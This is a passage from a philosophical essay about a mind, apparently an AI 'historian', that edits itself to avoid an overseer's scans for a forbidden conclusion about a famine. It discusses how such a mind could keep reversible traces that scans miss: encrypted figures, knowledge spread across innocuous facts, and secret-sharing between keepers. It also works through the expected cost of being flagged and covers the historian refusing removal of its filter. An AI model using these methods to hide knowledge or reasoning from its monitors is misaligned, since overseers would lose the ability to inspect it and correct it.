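If the historian gave itself a distaste for port records, restoring the old setting may not be enough to undo the effect. In the earlier example, that means raising the appeal of comparing port records with harvest returns from 4 back to 10. But if ten years of work had raised the appeal of parish registers from 7 to 12, the historian would still never open a port ledger.

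The historian could raise the appeal of the ledgers above 12, but that would make it keener on them than it had ever been. It would also have to know the original value. It can't work that out from how dull it finds ledgers now, although its publications from before the edit might give it a rough idea.

There is a little indirect evidence that tendencies are easier to bring back than knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* discusses language models whose developers had removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. A few examples in a prompt could still make these models behave harmfully. The researchers speculate that such tendencies, unlike scientific knowledge, do not depend on precise information from a small number of documents. If they are right, the historian's interest in grain might return without any particular ledger, though a tendency to write toxic text is not much like an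 interest in shipping.

### Relearning what was deleted

Deletion is easy to reverse if it only hid the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* reviews studies from 2024 and 2025 in which further training consistently undid existing methods of suppressing a model's knowledge. This took at most several hundred steps, and sometimes only a few dozen, where each step is a small adjustment to the model after it reads some text. Jain and colleagues, whom the paper quotes, suggested in 2023 that further training usually just adds a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do, which would explain why its abilities only appear to have changed.

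Even training on unrelated text can restore suppressed knowledge. The researchers scrambled how models processed information about biological threats, then trained them on Wikipedia articles, and the suppression soon stopped working. If the historian's memory behaved similarly, a shallow deletion might wear off while the historian was reading about church music. That would be welcome after the ban had ended, but during the scans the returning memory could trigger a flag without warning.

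After a thorough deletion, the historian would have to read the records again, if the archive still had them. It could not recover what it had learned from a witness who had since died. It would also have to study freight charges and grain storage again, because rereading the records would not repair the neighbouring knowledge that the deletion had damaged. In Ko and colleagues' models, such repairs also brought back some harmful content. The historian would no longer mind a similar side effect, because it would want the deleted knowledge back too.

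It would mind more about any falsehoods it had installed to hide the gap, since relearning the truth would not automatically remove them. The falsehoods may not even have made the deletion more secure. *Deep Ignorance* tested adding false biology to models' training and found no compelling evidence that this worked better than removing the true material. The false biology often raised the models' scores on questions about biological threats, perhaps because even false material made them more familiar with the subject's concepts.

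### Supplying what was never learned

Teaching a model something it never learned takes more training than restoring knowledge that was only suppressed. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained only on filtered text resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had only suppressed the knowledge afterwards.

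Even so, the ignorance may not have been permanent. The models were originally trained on 550 billion tokens, and the new material was only about 0.06 per cent of that. The researchers say that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms.

The models could also use the missing information as soon as they were given it. They did well on 1,000 multiple-choice questions when each question came with a passage containing the answer. A historian that had only read filtered documents could probably answer a question about the port ledger once someone gave it the ledger.

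But the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for non-experts who had the passage, so the test measured whether the models could find an answer, not whether they could reason like experts. A famine historian needs to know the tonnages well enough to think of them while reading a pamphlet about a strike. That might take years of study, even with every document available.

The safest course would be to combine further training with access to passages that contain the answers. None of the suppression methods the researchers tested withstood this combination, and neither did filtering the training data.

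### Giving up a belief and accepting it again

The historian may accept a lost fact again without recovering every conclusion it had based on that fact. Philosophers and computer scientists study this problem in the logic of belief change. The standard theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, AGM represents a mind's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that follows from them. K ÷ p is the set that remains after the mind gives up the belief p. Adding + p means accepting p and everything that then follows. The theory's most debated principle is the recovery postulate:

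K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p.

In words, a mind that gives up p and then accepts it again should have all its old beliefs back. This often seems right. If you stop believing you have a dollar in your pocket and then find that you do, you return to your earlier beliefs. Gärdenfors calls this requirement reasonable in a 1982 passage quoted in *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal* (2016). The requirement also expresses the idea that a mind should lose as little as possible when it gives up a belief.

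The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gave a well-known counterexample to the recovery postulate. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, and therefore also believes that she had a child. A friend then explains that the book is a novel, so the reader gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child, and with it the beliefs in a son and a daughter, since either would imply a child. Later, a reliable source says that Cleopatra did have a child. According to the recovery postulate, the reader should now believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the source mentioned neither.

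The postulate has this result because of what it requires the reader to keep. Accepting a belief adds only what follows from it together with the beliefs that remain. For the son to come back, the reader must still have believed, while doubting that there was any child, that

(s ∨ d) → s,

or "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". The reader must also have kept the matching conditional about a daughter. But the reader's only grounds for these conditionals came from the novel, so it seems wrong to keep them.

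The same is true of any belief b in K. If the mind still has the conditional p → b after giving up p, then accepting p again brings back b. Conversely, if accepting p again brings back b, then p → b already followed from the remaining beliefs, and in AGM whatever follows from a mind's beliefs is also a belief. The recovery postulate therefore holds exactly when the mind keeps a conditional trace, p → b, for every belief it used to have. The mind can keep all these traces without believing p, since every one of them is true if p is false.

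Traces can bring a belief back at the wrong time. In another of Hansson's examples, someone gives up the belief that George is a criminal, and with it the belief that he is a mass murderer. If they then learn that George is a shoplifter, and so a criminal after all, they would have to believe again that he is a mass murderer.

A historian could have the same trouble. Suppose it gave up the belief that the port had been unusually busy that winter, and with it the belief that the port had shipped an unusual tonnage of grain. If it kept the trace and then read that the port had shipped a lot of timber, it would conclude that the port had been busy, and its belief about grain would return, undoing the edit while the scans were still going on.

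*Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023) defends the recovery postulate as natural under its own interpretation of giving up a belief. But it grants that the postulate may be questionable as an account of how beliefs actually change, and the historian's edit would be an actual change of belief.

A mind could give up beliefs without keeping these traces, but logicians have not yet found a plausible way to do this for belief sets like K. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best candidate is severe withdrawal, which removes too much. For example, a scholar might believe that her car is outside her house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. If severe withdrawal lets her give up the first belief and keep the second, then she cannot give up the second without also losing the first.

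Another approach is to store only the beliefs a mind holds in their own right and derive the rest from them. The mind then loses a derived belief when it gives up the beliefs that support it. Suppose the historian gives up the belief that the port shipped any grain that winter, and so also the belief that it shipped 40,000 tons. If a colleague later mentions that the port did ship some grain, the historian still has to find the ledger to learn how much. This seems sensible and leaves no conditional behind, but it gives up recovery.

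Chopra, Ghose and Meyer argue in *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* that the counterexamples leave out where the information comes from, and that recovery should hold when both pieces come from the same source. In their version of the Cleopatra case, somebody tells the reader that Cleopatra had no children. If the same person later says that she did, the reader no longer has a reason for doubt and should believe again that she had a son and a daughter. But if somebody else says so, the first person's reasons still stand.

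On this view, the historian has a good claim to recover all its beliefs about the famine. It gave them up because of the scans and had no reason to think them false, so when the scans stop, its reason for giving them up is gone. But the historian can know this only if it or somebody else recorded that reason.

### Whether a reversible edit leaves a trace

The recovery postulate suggests that a mind can undo an edit from within only if the edit leaves something behind that a scan could find. In AGM, the set of conditionals remains. Outside AGM, too, a mind can undo an edit from within only if the edit leaves something behind.

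Suppose two historians are identical except that one has read a tonnage of 40,000 in the port ledger and the other has read 90,000. Both delete the figure. If they are now exactly alike, neither has anything left that could determine which figure to restore, so at least one would get it wrong. To undo the deletion without outside help, they must keep something that differs between them. Distinguishing 1,024 possible tonnages would take at least ten binary digits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

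It is less certain that a scan could find or understand this information. If the historian encrypted the figure, a scan would detect a block of unreadable data and might flag it as suspicious. Somebody must also hold the key. The overseer may find it if the historian keeps it, but if an outsider keeps it, the historian can no longer undo the edit alone.

The trace might also look like ordinary knowledge. Suppose the historian deletes the tonnage but still knows that the treasury's income from the export duty doubled, that the duty was a fixed sum per ton, and that exports the year before were 20,000 tons. It can then work out that they rose to 40,000. A scan might find nothing odd about these facts, but they still let the historian reach the conclusion the filter was supposed to block.

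Detecting the edit and lifting it are more closely connected when the edit is a gate. Cyberey and Evans found a direction that was a good measure of how strongly the model was suppressing its reasoning, and reversing that direction brought the reasoning back. An overseer with the same tool could both detect the gate and lift it.

An overseer could look for an incomplete deletion by giving a copy of the historian a little training and checking how quickly the missing knowledge came back. *Deep Ignorance* mentions several researchers who treat resistance to such retraining as evidence that a model really lacks an ability. If the historian recovered the tonnages after an afternoon's training, it had probably known them before.

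A trace may still be worth the risk, since having a filter is not itself an offence. In the earlier example, the historian lost 240 over the 15 years that its filter stayed after a five-year ban. Suppose the trace left by a removable filter adds 0.01 to the yearly probability of a flag, and a flag means a loss of 400. Over five years, the expected loss is 5 × 0.01 × 400 = 20, and the historian avoids the loss of 240 if it removes the filter as soon as the ban ends. For a historian one flag away from destruction, the expected loss would be about 200, still less than 240. But if the ban lasted the full 20 years, the first historian would have an expected loss of 80 from the trace and no benefit from being able to remove the filter.

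### Restoring or merging a reserve copy

If a reserve copy of the mind was stored before the edit, the mind doesn't need to keep traces inside itself. Whoever holds the copy can run it, and it will have the harvest returns, half of the port records and its old curiosity. It will not know what caused the famine, because the historian stored it before drawing that conclusion. It will also remember the ban, so if the scans are still going on, it will have the same reason to install a filter.

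If the copy replaces a historian that has lived with its filter for ten years, the replacement also erases those ten years. The historian may have learned a language, trained students and written a good history of church music. The copy would know none of this, and might not recognise the historian's colleague of nine years. No filtered mind would be left, but it seems misleading to call this removing the historian's filter.

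The copy could instead run alongside the historian. That would leave two minds, one of them still filtered, but the copy could read the historian's work and point out anything the historian had missed.

Merging the two would preserve more. The historian could take the missing memories from the copy, or the copy could take on the historian's ten years of experience. Either way, the merged mind would include beliefs the historian formed under the filter, and any of them might be wrong in a way the historian could not notice.

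Some conflicts between the two minds would be easy to see. For example, the copy would never have heard of the earlier scholar the historian invented to explain its boredom with port ledgers. Motives are harder to reconcile. If comparing port records with harvest returns has an appeal of 10 for the copy and 4 for the historian, averaging the two gives the merged mind a 7, a level of interest that neither had.

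Finding less obvious mistakes would take a lot of checking. Suppose the historian formed 6,000 beliefs in those ten years, and 300 of them depend, directly or indirectly, on something the filter blocked. If it cannot tell which 300, it has to recheck all 6,000. At ten a day, this would take 600 days, compared with 30 days if it could pick out the 300.

### Keeping a record of reasons

To pick them out, the merged mind needs to know why the historian believed each thing. A list of beliefs is not enough, because two minds can believe the same things for different reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob believes she will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When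 they learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to.

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems, from 1979, are programs that keep track of such reasons. They store with each belief the other beliefs it depends on, and can also record that a belief depends on the absence of another. When a reason fails, the system withdraws only the beliefs that relied on it and have no other support.

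Suppose the historian had kept such a record while its filter was working, and the merged mind now learns from the ledger that the port shipped an unusual amount of grain that winter.

| Belief formed under the filter | Recorded reasons | After the ledger comes back |
|---|---|---|
| The dockworkers' union asked for higher pay | Union minutes | Stands |
| The dockworkers' strike was about pay | The union asked for higher pay; no sign that the port was unusually busy | Recheck |
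| A later law on wages was a response to the strike | The strike was about pay; the text of the law | Recheck |
| There were fewer baptisms that winter | Parish registers | Stands |

The ledger does not contradict the second belief, since dockworkers at a busy port may still strike over pay. But it removes one reason for that belief, so the mind should now consider whether they struck over long hours instead. The belief about the law also needs rechecking because it depends on the belief about the strike, but the union's demand and the baptisms do not need rechecking.

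This works only because the historian recorded that it had seen no sign of a busy port. A filtered historian might never have thought to check for one. It might have written only that it knew of no objection, which is true of nearly everything it believes. The merged mind would then have to recheck every belief marked with that note.

A more detailed record would make the filter easier to remove, but it would also reveal more during the scans, because it would show that the historian's beliefs depended on not knowing about the port. The historian could keep the record in the archive instead of its own memory, although the overseer might read it there. The historian would also have to choose the details before the edit, perhaps by deciding that every explanation of a strike must note how busy the port was. Afterwards, the filter might keep it from seeing why anyone would want to know that.

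## Who would ask for the filter's removal, and who answers for it

The filter stays after the ban is lifted unless somebody asks for its removal, and the historian sees no reason to ask. It finds port ledgers dull, has plenty of other work and believes that drought caused the famine. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people who change their own motives may fail to foresee the drawbacks and then be unwilling to change back, because their new motives give them a reason to resist. A thought filter can last even without a motive to keep it, if the mind can't see what removing it would achieve.

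### A filter that people switch on and off

In "Liking What You See" (translated into Czech as *Když se vám líbí, co vidíte*), Ted Chiang imagines a filter that is easy to revoke. People with calliagnosia see faces as clearly as anyone and can tell a straight nose from a crooked one, but feel no response to beauty. A programmable drug blocks the response, and a helmet switches the drug on or off.

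Tamera has had calli since childhood because her parents wanted it. When she turns eighteen, she has it switched off, and some of the faces in a nurse's photographs then seem to glow. She persuades Garrett, her former boyfriend, to try going without it too. He dislikes what he sees in the mirror and has his switched back on.

Both already know they have a filter. Even as a child, Tamera knew that other people saw something in faces that she didn't, and she and her friends guessed which film actors were good-looking. She can ask people without calli what they see, follow every argument against having it, and try a day without it before deciding.

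The historian could keep some of these advantages. The overseer allows it to know about the ban, so it could remember that it has a filter and why. But it can't safely switch the filter off for a day while the scans continue, and colleagues who know what it is missing have good reason not to tell it. Its filter also blocks some of the reasoning it would need to decide whether it wants a filter, whereas calli doesn't affect Tamera's reasoning.

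Someone can know they have a filter and still not notice when it matters. In the story, students vote on whether to make calli compulsory on their campus, and a speaker warns them that people with calli would not notice a manager promoting attractive employees over plain ones. A historian that knew about its filter could likewise fail to notice when a letter required the comparison the filter blocks. It would need a cruder rule, such as passing every question about trade in a famine year to somebody else.

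The essay *Not Loving Liking What You See* criticizes Chiang for neglecting how reversal affects memories, since people might be disgusted by memories that once enchanted them. The story does include a mild case, in which Tamera's room-mate looks at old photographs of Garrett and considers him distinctly below average, but Tamera still finds him sweet. The historian might have a harder time rereading ten years of its own work on rainfall. If it expected this, it might refuse removal out of embarrassment, even if it fully understood what the filter did.

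### Binding a later self

Suppose that before its edit, the historian leaves an instruction to remove the filter when the ban ends. The ban ends and a technician arrives, but the historian refuses the removal. It is content, and it distrusts a stranger who wants to alter its mind.

The classic case of someone who plans for his own later refusal is Odysseus, who has to sail past the Sirens. In *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*, Kornhauser says Odysseus would most like to hear their song and get home. Failing that, he would rather take another route than be wrecked. But once he hears the song, he will prefer the rocks. He can have himself tied to the mast, so that he hears the song but can't act on it. Or he can fill his ears with wax, which is more like a thought filter, and which Kornhauser counts as deliberate ignorance.

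In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster used the story to analyse how people who know they will be irrational can bind themselves. He argued that they must start some process in the outside world, so a firm resolution isn't enough. The historian's edit happens inside its own mind, but it then works without any further resolve, so it seems to meet the purpose of Elster's condition, though not its wording.

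In Homer's version, Odysseus has himself tied up and puts the wax in his crew's ears. The crew can't hear whether the song has stopped, but they can see the island fall behind them. The historian's filter likewise needs an end signal that it does not block. The signal could be a date or the number of a repealed regulation, but the filter might block an announcement about grain exports.

Some psychiatric patients make similar plans. In an advance directive, someone with a recurring illness such as bipolar disorder can state, while well, what treatment they want in a crisis. Some directives, often called Ulysses contracts, ask doctors to give that treatment even if the patient refuses it at the time. Their legal force varies, but Dutch law, for example, provides for them.

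These directives are a fairly good precedent for the historian's instruction, with two differences. A patient has usually been through earlier episodes and knows what refusing was like, whereas the historian has never had a filter before. The filtered historian also would not seem ill, because it could reason, remember and explain itself as well as anyone on almost every subject.

The law can deal with an incapacity this narrow. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind leaves them unable to understand, retain, use or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate their choice. By that standard, the historian might be able to manage its money and students but lack capacity to decide about its filter, because it could not weigh what the filter hides.

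### Whether the earlier or the later self should prevail

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses a harder case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease, seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness she got after developing dementia. He distinguishes people's interest in pleasant experiences from their "critical interests" in living the kind of life they think worthwhile. He thinks Margo's earlier wishes should prevail, even though she enjoys her life, because she can no longer judge what makes it worthwhile.

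The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should attend to the patient as she is now. People who sign such documents may know little about living with dementia and may wrongly assume it is miserable. A patient may also have changed so much that her earlier wishes have less authority over her.

On Dworkin's view, the technician should probably remove the filter, because the earlier historian cared about understanding famines and could judge what would be lost by installing it, while the present one can't. The same argument could support keeping the filter if the earlier historian had asked for it to be permanent. But Dworkin respects earlier wishes because they express the person's own values, so his view gives less support to a request made mainly out of fear of the overseer.

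Dresser's view favours the historian's refusal, because removing the filter might spoil some of the friendships and projects the historian has built up over ten years. But her point about ignorance applies to both versions of the historian, since the earlier one didn't know what life with the filter would be like, just as the present one doesn't know what life would be like without it.

Doctors cannot restore Margo for a week and ask her opinion, but the technician could save the historian's filtered state, lift the filter for a week, and restore that state if the historian still wanted it. The unfiltered historian would be biased, since it would have its curiosity back and would probably want to keep it. But it could understand what both versions valued, which the filtered one could not. This seems a good enough reason to hold the trial over the historian's objection, though not to keep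 the filter off if the historian still objects afterwards. Garrett has tried living without calli, so his choice deserves respect for the same reason.

### Arranging the removal in advance

The historian could avoid this dispute by giving the filter an expiry date, so that nobody has to ask for its removal. But it would have to guess how long the ban will last. If the government has a 5 per cent chance of lifting the ban each year, as assumed earlier, the ban has about a 60 per cent chance of still being in force after ten years (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A ten-year filter would probably lapse too soon, perhaps while the historian had a port ledger open. If the filtered historian could extend the date, it might keep doing so for ever, because it would see no drawback. It would be better for the filter to lapse on a day when the ledgers are closed, and for the unfiltered historian to decide whether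 to renew it.

Removal could instead depend on a change in the law, which is closer to the historian's reason for having the filter. A small program could check the official gazette and switch the filter off when the regulation is repealed. This fails if the government stops enforcing the ban without repealing it, or if there was never a written rule, as in Oceania. It also fails if the next government restores the ban. Bostrom and Shulman imagine "treaty bots", AIs that carry out agreements requiring judgement. Such a bot might be able to tell when a ban had ended in practice, but the historian would have to trust its judgement as well as its loyalty.

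A third party could log the date of the edit, the filter's design and the conditions for removing it. Kornhauser describes a similar division of knowledge in drug trials, where the experimenter decides that doctors, patients and analysts will not know who received the drug. But trials have a planned end and an experimenter who wants the results. The log's keeper might lose interest, go out of business or take a bribe. Even a loyal keeper would need the authority to act when the historian refused to have the filter removed, so the log should include the historian's original instruction.

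The last arrangement relies on a reserve copy that has the old curiosity and no filter. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a mind could observe the effects of later modifications and approve or veto them. The archive could wake the copy at intervals, show it the historian's recent work and the current law, and ask whether the filter should stay. The copy might be badly out of date, and Dresser would question letting it judge by the earlier self's standards. The copy would also be subject to the scan while awake.

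That risk makes it hard to choose how often to wake the copy. Suppose each review has a 0.05 probability of a flag, and a flag means a loss of 400. The expected loss per review is then 20, so yearly reviews would cancel out what the filter saves. But if reviews are rare, the historian may keep a useless filter for years after the ban has ended, losing 16 a year.

With a 5 per cent chance of repeal each year, the ban lasts 20 years on average. If the archive wakes the copy every T years, it holds about 20/T reviews during the ban and discovers the repeal about T/2 years late. The total expected cost is therefore roughly

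20 × 20/T + 16 × T/2 = 400/T + 8T.

This is lowest, at about 113, with a review every seven years, compared with 408 with a review every year and 180 with one every 20 years. A review that checked only whether the ban was still in force would be safer and could happen more often, but it would not show whether the filter was doing unexpected damage.

A prudent historian would probably combine these arrangements. Repeal would normally trigger the removal, a distant expiry date would trigger it if repeal never came, and an outsider would hold the instruction in case the historian objected.

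### Whether a record endangers its keeper

Under the archive's rule, keeping a record of the forbidden subject mostly wouldn't expose the keeper to the overseer. Minds are allowed to know what the ban says, so the keeper could record that the historian has a gate covering the regulation, and how to open it, without including any evidence about the famine. The keeper would then have no more reason to reach the forbidden conclusion than anyone else who had read the ban.

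The objection is stronger if the log describes the filter in detail. A keeper who reads a list of the facts that the gate keeps apart, such as port tonnages and harvest returns for the same winter, has nearly everything needed to reach the conclusion. A log meant to reverse a deletion might have to contain the figures themselves. Under a stricter ban, merely having the forbidden sentence in mind could be an offence.

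The historian could split sensitive information between two keepers. Suppose one digit of the filter's release code is 6. The historian gives one keeper a random digit, say 9, and gives the other a 7, because 9 + 7 = 16, which ends in 6. The keepers can recover the digit together, but neither can work it out alone because the other's number could be anything. The historian can split the rest of the log in the same way. This protects the keepers from reading what they hold, but not from an overseer that punishes people for holding unreadable files. If one keeper dies or loses their part, the filter may also stay in place.

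A log can also incriminate the historian. It shows that the historian once thought it might reach the forbidden conclusion, and a suspicious overseer could treat that as nearly as bad as reaching it.

### An inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman's inspector, which discards its memories after reporting whether a crime is taking place, might reduce the motive for a filter. Minds might accept a more thorough inspection if they knew their legitimate secrets would stay private, and a more thorough inspection should produce fewer mistakes.

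This would mainly help innocent minds. The cataloguer's filter was worth having because it meant a loss of 16 instead of an expected loss of 20 from false flags. If an inspector with full access could tell that the cataloguer was only sorting records by date, the probability of a flag might fall from 0.05 to 0.01 and the expected loss to 4. That is less than the loss from the filter, so the cataloguer would have no reason to edit itself.

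The historian would gain nothing from an inspector that still reported the forbidden conclusion. Only a narrower reporting rule, such as one that covered forging records but not thinking about exports, would remove the historian's motive.

Forgetting would also make mistakes harder to correct. If the inspector wrongly reported the historian, it could not later say what it had seen. The historian would need a saved copy of its state from the time of the inspection so that a second inspector could check the result.

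Minds would also have to trust that the inspector forgets. Even if its source code were public, they would need to know that the overseer was running the published version. In discussing treaty bots, Bostrom and Shulman point out that a less capable party may fail to detect a subtle hidden function. A mind that wrongly trusted the inspector might think more freely and be worse off than under an ordinary scan.

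An inspector that the historian could trust would make the reserve copy's reviews much safer. The overseer could let the inspector replace the usual scan and watch the copy while it examined the famine records. The copy would answer only "keep" or "remove", and the archive would then return it to its stored state. But the overseer would have to be willing to let the copy think the forbidden thought during the review.

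### Blame for what the filter hides

Suppose the historian answers the neighbouring government's letter about grain exports with its page about rainfall. The neighbour keeps exporting grain, and people starve. The historian did not know its answer left out anything important, but it had made itself unable to know.

The philosopher Holly Smith analysed such cases in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), where she calls the earlier choice that causes the ignorance a "benighting act". In her best-known example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He would have known better if he had read a recent article in his medical journal, and not reading it was the benighting act. The historian's edit is more deliberate, since the doctor did not set out to stay ignorant.

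Philosophers disagree about whether a person who commits a benighting act is also to blame for the later harm. Some think the person is to blame only for the act. Suppose two historians install the same filter for the same reasons, but only one receives such a letter. They chose equally badly, so it seems unfair to blame one more than the other just because one received the letter. Others think people can be to blame for harm they risked, even if they had no control over it when it happened. Most people blame a drunk driver who kills someone for the death as well as the drinking.

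Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have argued for a stricter condition, that people are to blame for what they do in ignorance only if the ignorance results from something they did while knowing it was wrong. This excuses many people, since most ignorance has no such origin, but it might not excuse the historian. Before its edit, the historian considered that the forbidden thought might help to prevent another famine, and if it cared only about itself, it gave this no weight. Such a historian did not foresee the letter, but it did foresee this kind of harm, and it would be to blame even under this condition if it knew that ignoring other people's lives was wrong.

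It is less clear who is responsible when a broad filter accidentally blocks harmless thoughts. Kornhauser describes a woman who relies on a navigation app until her own sense of direction deteriorates, and asks whether this counts as deliberate ignorance. The historian similarly did not mean to lose its knowledge of freight charges. If that loss led to harm, it would be fairer to accuse the historian of carelessness than of deliberate ignorance.

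Hiding the filter is harder to excuse than installing it. If the historian remembers that it has a filter, it can warn the archive and pass the letter to a colleague. It loses this chance to prevent the harm if it deletes the memory, which the ban did not require it to do. The deletion is a further benighting act and may deserve more blame than installing the filter.

Others may share the responsibility. In another of Kornhauser's examples, a sales manager submits fraudulent figures, a finance officer turns them into a report, and the chief executive makes false statements based on it. Blame depends on what knowledge we attribute to each of them. If the archive's director knew about the filter and still gave the historian the letter, the director would be responsible for much of what followed.

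Copies make responsibility harder to assign. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances of an AI might share responsibility, much as we hold people responsible for what they did when they were younger. Suppose the historian stored a reserve copy after deciding to edit itself but before installing the filter. The filtered historian that wrote the letter may not remember that decision. The copy took part in it and could at least understand the accusation, even though it didn't write the letter.

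### Wilful blindness

Courts have long dealt with people who avoid knowing what would make them guilty. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a dispute over a copied deep fryer, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact very probably exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A court can treat a defendant who meets both conditions as if they had known the fact.

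The historian certainly took deliberate steps. Whether it believed that exports had very probably caused the famine depends on how much it had worked out from the harvest returns. If it only thought that the port records might show this, it would not meet the standard.

Timing is a bigger problem, because a courier who refuses to look inside a suspicious suitcase still suspects what is in it while carrying it across the border, but the historian suspects nothing by the time the letter arrives. In that respect it resembles someone who chose to get drunk and so fails to notice a risk. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, such a person can still count as reckless if they would have noticed the risk sober. Under a similar rule for filters, the historian could count as reckless if it would have seen the danger in its reply without the edit.

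### A formal account of the excuse

A more lenient logical account, *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025), builds on the philosopher Rik Peels's view that ignorance fully excuses people only if they believe the truth to be false or have never considered it. People who have considered it and suspended judgement have at most a partial excuse. In one of Peels's examples, a father gives his daughter chocolate that a stranger has poisoned. He is blameless if he had no reason to suspect this, but partly to blame if he had heard on the news that somebody was poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood.

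Kubyshkina and colleagues represent a mind's situation by the actual world, w, and the other worlds it considers. A sentence can be true, false or neither in each world, where "neither" means that the mind does not consider the question there. They write Ip for "the agent is excusably ignorant that p", and define it as follows:

Ip is true at w if p is true at w but not at any other world the agent considers from w.

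Let p be "exporting grain now may cause people to starve". When the letter arrives, p is true, but the filtered historian considers only worlds in which rainfall matters and the question of exports does not arise. So the historian is ignorant of p (Ip). The account applies only if the ignorance also concerns something that matters to blame, such as a duty or the consequences of an action. The historian's ignorance meets this condition because the historian does not foresee what its reply may lead to.

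However, this definition covers only the historian's ignorance when it replies, not the cause of that ignorance. It would apply equally to a historian that had never had access to the records. The account may therefore show that the historian has an excuse for its reply, considered on its own, but it does not settle whether the historian has an excuse for the edit or for the harm that the edit made likely.

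The account also describes how news can end an excuse. When an agent hears p, it starts to consider a world in which p is true, so Ip becomes false. Even telling the agent that it is ignorant of p has this effect, because that implies p is true. But the agent can disregard news that contradicts something it already knows.

A gate creates a difficulty for this part of the account. If the letter had said that continued exports might cause starvation, the account would treat the historian as informed and no longer excused, because nothing the historian knew would contradict the warning. But the gate might have kept the historian from understanding it. To handle this case, the logic would have to distinguish receiving news from being able to understand it.

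### If the penalty amounted to coercion

So far, the historian has seemed free to refuse the edit. If the overseer's threat left the historian no reasonable choice, much of the blame moves to the overseer, including blame for harm the overseer never intended. An overseer that punishes thoughts severely and knows that minds can edit themselves can expect broad filters and some of the mistakes they cause.

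The Model Penal Code allows this excuse, duress, only when the threat was of unlawful force that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. A threat to cut off access to an archive would hardly qualify. A threat to destroy the mind would be serious enough, but a government that had legalised such destruction could deny that the force was unlawful. Morally, that reply seems weak when the offence is a conclusion about history. It would be stronger if the offence were tormenting beings inside the mind, since nobody is entitled to torment them.

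Even real coercion excuses only what the threat made necessary. If a removable filter would have protected the historian just as well, fear of the overseer does not excuse a permanent one. That fear also does not excuse deleting the memory of the filter if keeping the memory would have been safe.

Coercion also affects which of the historian's wishes others should follow. A request never to remove the filter might only repeat what the threat demanded. A request to remove it when the ban ends is better evidence of what the historian wanted, because the overseer gave the historian no reason to ask for that. Bostrom and Shulman warn that even informed consent cannot reliably protect AIs when somebody has engineered that consent. A filter can produce a mind that sincerely consents to staying as it is.

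Once the ban has ended, the historian can hardly be blamed for keeping a filter if it cannot see any reason to remove it. The duty to act falls on those who know about the filter, such as the keeper of the log, the archive and the new government. Kornhauser notes that an oppressive regime may demand an amnesty before giving up power, and that under an amnesty people are asked to forget the regime's wrongs. A government that repealed the ban but left the filters in place would give the old regime much of that forgetting while getting nothing in return. It would also deprive any inquiry into the famine of the historians best able to help.
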